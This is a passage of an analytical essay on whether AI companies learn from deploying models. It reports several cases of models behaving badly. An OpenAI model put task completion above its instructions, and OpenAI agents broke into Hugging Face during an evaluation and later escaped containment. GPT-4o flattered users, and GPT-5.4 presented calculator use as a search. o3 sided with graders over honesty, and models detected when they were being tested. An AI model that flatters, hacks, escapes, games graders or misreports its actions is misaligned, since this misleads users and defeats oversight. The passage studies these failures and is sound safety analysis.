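Before restoring access, OpenAI replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and the company judged everything they missed to be low severity. By July 20, several weeks after access resumed, it had seen no serious circumvention. OpenAI concluded that no fixed set of tests can anticipate every behaviour, and that starting with limited use had let it fix the gaps before giving more people access. However, the replay mainly showed that the safeguards could catch the failures they were built around, which is much easier than catching new ones.

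Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems*, praised the pause and agreed that small increases in capability give early warnings. But he thought OpenAI hadn't fixed the underlying problem, which was that the model put finishing its task above following its instructions. A company that uses each warning only to "patch the marginal issue over and over" will eventually face a failure its patches don't cover. Mowshowitz also asked why the earlier safeguards had caught the behaviour only afterwards. The behaviour didn't surprise him, since theorists had long predicted that capable AI would treat restrictions as obstacles.

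OpenAI and Mowshowitz largely agree that OpenAI learned something from the use of this model, and that the use of earlier models had not prepared the company. They disagree about whether it learned a general lesson or only how to handle one set of incidents.

The next incident supports Mowshowitz. A day after describing the pause, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face during an evaluation. *OpenAI has already ended an internal pause*, a post on the Alignment Forum, points out that the new safeguards were off at the time. OpenAI had left them off deliberately to measure the models' hacking ability. It already had evidence that a persistent model might escape containment, which was surely relevant to a test of hacking. In this case, the failure carried over to a setting where the safeguards were not in use.

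The same post objects that OpenAI restored access without publishing the standard it applied. It found almost no conditions for resuming work that were as definite as companies' capability thresholds, apart from some on security. Without such conditions, outsiders can't tell whether a company has fixed a problem or just become used to it.

OpenAI later moved partway towards its critics' position. In an August statement that Mowshowitz quotes, it said it now required "stronger evidence of aligned behavior throughout all of training". After the escape in September, it abandoned the training run and planned a new one, a response that comes closer to addressing the cause.

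### Flattery after GPT-4o

A more ordinary failure, in April 2025, is a good test of whether companies learn from public release. OpenAI updated GPT-4o, one of the models in ChatGPT, and made it far too agreeable, a fault researchers call sycophancy. It flattered people and encouraged their anger, doubts and impulsive plans. OpenAI finished releasing the update on April 25 and began withdrawing it three days later.

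OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company had begun to reward the model in training for thumbs-up ratings from users. Along with other changes, this probably weakened the reward that had kept flattery in check. Staff had discussed the risk for a while, but none of the tests before launch measured it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI overruled them because its other tests looked good and the small number of users who tried the update liked it.

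Two days of public use then revealed the flattery that the tests had missed, as supporters of gradual deployment would expect. But a simple test for flattery or more attention to the testers might have revealed it without a release.

OpenAI added such tests, as it had promised. Its *GPT-5 System Card* (August 2025) reports a flattery score of 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o and 0.052 for GPT-5's main model (lower is better). In early trials with real users, flattery was 69% less common for free users and 75% less common for paying ones. However, OpenAI had also used a flattery score as a reward when training GPT-5, so the model may have learned to do well on OpenAI's own measure in particular.

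An outside test, *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), found a smaller success. In conversations held through ChatGPT's ordinary interface, GPT-5 flattered less than GPT-4o and pushed back more, but it still averaged nearly one sycophantic behaviour per turn. The version of GPT-5 that OpenAI offers to software developers also changed so much within two months, under the same name, that a user's accurate opinion of it in August would have been wrong by October. In August, bad behaviours were about ten times as common as good ones, and by October the good ones were more common by a similar factor.

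Other companies' models have not improved steadily either. *The Granularity Gap* (2026) gave three successive generations of Google's Gemini models average flattery scores of 1.43, 1.83 and 1.48. Flattery got modestly worse in the second generation, then returned to about its original level in the third. Anthropic's own audit, described in *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (2026), found a small improvement, from 1.77 for Claude Opus 5 to 1.60 for Opus 5.5 on a scale where 1 is best and 10 is worst. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) sent the same 60 opening messages to 102 models from 17 companies and found no tendency for newer models to flatter more.

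Discouraging flattery can make models too cold. *FIGS* (2026) tested eight recent models and found that they were often sycophantic but rarely cold. When the researchers instructed them to put accuracy first, all eight became less sycophantic, but they also failed more often in conversations that called for empathy. That failure rate rose from 0.9% to 15.5% for GPT-6 Astra and from 5.5% to 41.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. A company that tested only for flattery would have recorded an improvement in both models.

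Users may themselves have learned to discount flattery. In an experiment with 1,500 people, Conlon and Schwardmann asked participants which way they were leaning on decisions such as how to invest or how much to give away. Some then discussed the decision with a chatbot, which gave 63% more arguments for a participant's initial view than against it. These discussions brought the choices of people with opposite leanings closer together by 0.22 standard deviations, although most of the 249 experts surveyed had expected them to drive people further apart. The effect was larger among people who used AI at least weekly. They may have known how much of the agreement to ignore, but they may also have differed from other participants in ways unrelated to experience.

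### Forecasting the next model's failures

Companies also use conversations with one model to predict how often the next will misbehave. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes the method. OpenAI takes real conversations, removes identifying details and the old model's last reply, and has the new model write a replacement. Another model then checks the replacements for known and new kinds of misbehaviour. After release, OpenAI can compare its predictions with how often the new model misbehaved.

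OpenAI applied this to about 1.3 million conversations with its GPT-5 series. Its predictions were typically off by a factor of 1.5. For example, if a failure occurred 10 times in 100,000 replies, OpenAI might have predicted 15. For GPT-5.4, it finalised its predictions for 20 kinds of misbehaviour before looking at the results.

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, the full paper by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, also compared these predictions with the much simpler prediction that each kind of failure would remain as common as in the previous model. The simulation was closer for only 11 of the 20 kinds, and no more accurate overall. The simple prediction did well because 9 of the 20 rates changed by a factor of less than 1.5. Among the 11 that changed more, the simulation was closer for 8.

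This is some of the best evidence that failures carry over, at least between models that a company releases a few months apart. It also shows that good average accuracy can hide a serious error. GPT-5.4 sometimes used a web browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search, a behavior that first appeared in GPT-5.1. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real figure was 35.2, about 21 times as many. Williams and colleagues attribute most of the error to differences between the simulation and the real product, which they may be able to fix, rather than to a change in what users asked.

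Rare failures are harder to measure. OpenAI doesn't expect the method to measure anything that happens less than once in 200,000 messages. If a failure occurs once in ten million conversations, a sample of a million has only about a 10% chance of containing it. A service with over a billion weekly users would still have such failures every week, and some could be very harmful.

The method would also have been poor at predicting how the long-running model would behave, because it normally has the new model write only one reply at a time and so can't show what builds up over days of work. OpenAI has extended it to AI agents, using 120,000 records of its employees' work with GPT-5.4 to predict how GPT-5.5 would behave. The newer model was worse in most categories of misbehaviour, so a new release doesn't always behave better than the last.

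Detecting some kinds of misbehaviour depends on reading the model's written reasoning. OpenAI reports in its system card for GPT-6 Astra that the model is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol. A company can therefore get better at predicting failures while some of those failures become harder to detect in its models.

### Models that learn what the grader wants

Another tendency persisted and grew stronger within a single training run. During reinforcement learning, an automated grader scores the model's work. The model may learn to do what its developers want, or to do whatever it predicts the grader will reward. The two kinds of model behave identically as long as the grader rewards what the developers want.

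Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to distinguish seeking a grader's reward from following developers' wishes. They trained two copies of a model on different sets of invented documents. One copy learned that the grader rewarded finishing tasks while OpenAI's leaders preferred honesty, and the other learned the reverse. They then gave both copies a coding task that could be finished only by breaking a promise to a supervisor. A model that followed only its developers' wishes should have broken the promise more often when it believed the leaders wanted the task finished.

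They tested an early and a late version from a training run for OpenAI's o3.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Both versions sided with the grader, but the late one did so far more strongly. The researchers found a similar upward trend when they averaged the results of 14 coding tests about harmless style choices, such as which quotation marks to use. When the documents instead described a conflict between users and OpenAI's leaders, with no grader involved, the models' preferences changed comparatively little over the training run. This suggests that training made the models more responsive to graders in particular.

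The trend was stronger in some tests than in others. The run also included no safety training, so the figures don't describe the o3 that people used. Still, the result partly supports Boaz Barak's expectation that bad tendencies will grow gradually and be visible early, because testing only the early version would have revealed a milder form of the later problem.

The tendency also makes other experience less informative. A model that behaves well because it detects a test may pass every test and then behave differently when it detects none. A clean record already can't rule out a dangerous threshold further ahead, and it is even weaker evidence if the model could tell it was being observed. Models often can tell, and when OpenAI asked GPT-5.2 to distinguish tests from real use, it recognised conventional tests almost every time. It labelled about 5% of real conversations as tests, and about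 the same share of simulated conversations built from real use, which is a strong argument for building tests this way.

Training a model on its past failures may not help much either. Højmark and colleagues warn that the model might learn only what graders reward in those situations, and keep its general habit of pleasing them. Mowshowitz criticised this kind of patching. GPT-4o's flattery may have been a related problem, since its training rewarded users' approval. But the model could have learned to flatter simply because flattery earned high ratings, without any notion of who was rating it.

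### How far behind is the public?

Even if each model were a perfect guide to the next, people could learn only from the models they use. In 2026, the public got the companies' strongest models at least weeks or months after the companies had them.

| Model | Outsiders first learned of it | Public access | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's long-running model | About May 2026 | None by July 20 | At least 2 months |
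| Anthropic's Mythos Preview | April 7 | June 9, through Fable 5, a similar model with safeguards | 9 weeks |
| OpenAI's Astra | August | By September 11 | About 5 weeks |

These delays are minimums, because companies work with a model before they announce it.

The length of a delay is a poor measure of how much more capable the restricted model is. Epoch AI estimated from about fifteen tests that Mythos Preview was seven months ahead of the trend in hacking, with a 90% interval of three to thirteen months. GPT-5.5, which the public could use, was about three months ahead. The restricted model therefore led the public one by roughly four months of normal progress, but the intervals overlap, so the lead could have been much smaller or larger.

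Other tests found a smaller difference. Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026) reported in May that GPT-5.5-Cyber, OpenAI's model for security work, seemed as good as Mythos at finding and exploiting flaws. Epoch AI explains that some comparisons with the ordinary GPT-5.5 were also close because testers had used an early internal version of Mythos, which was about as good as GPT-5.5. Others were close because the tests were so easy that both models scored near the maximum. People who relied on those tests would have underestimated the restricted model.

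Experts also disagree about whether Mythos Preview was a surprise. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, calls it a step up in a field already improving quickly. Mowshowitz argues in *Claude Mythos #3* that it fits the earlier trend, given its greater size and the time since previous models. But he considers the renewed ability to build larger models itself a break from the trend, which leaves the public no better prepared.

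Even specialists have struggled to measure the trend. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model* reports that the institute estimated in November 2025 that AI's hacking abilities were doubling every eight months. By February it had shortened its estimate to 4.7 months, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded even the faster trend. Over a year, the first estimate implies 2.8-fold growth and the second 5.9-fold, so a bank that planned its defences around the first would have prepared for less than half the growth implied by the second.

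Most people are further behind than these comparisons suggest, because they don't use the best public models at their highest reasoning settings. Many models can spend more or less time reasoning before they answer. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 August Updates* explains that the company runs its safety tests at the lowest settings, which account for the vast majority of use, but tests dangerous capabilities at the highest setting to measure the most a model can do. Ordinary users therefore mostly see something close to the least a model can do, even though a determined attacker could pay to use the highest setting.

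This probably leads people to underestimate current AI, but the evidence is indirect. Li and colleagues cite a study in which people who knew more about ChatGPT saw greater risks in it, while people who had used it tended to recognise its benefits. This fits the idea that everyday use teaches people what a model is good for but little about the most it could do. The study doesn't show that users of free or older models have less accurate beliefs than users of the best ones.

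Researchers could test this by describing 20 tasks, from booking a trip to finding a flaw in a bank's software, and asking people which of them the best available model could complete. If people who use only free or older models named 8, paying users named 12 and the model completed 15, both groups would have underestimated it, the first by more. That difference alone wouldn't prove that using weaker models caused the larger underestimate, because people who pay for AI probably follow news about it more closely. To check, the researchers could give some of the first group the best model for a month and then ask everyone again.
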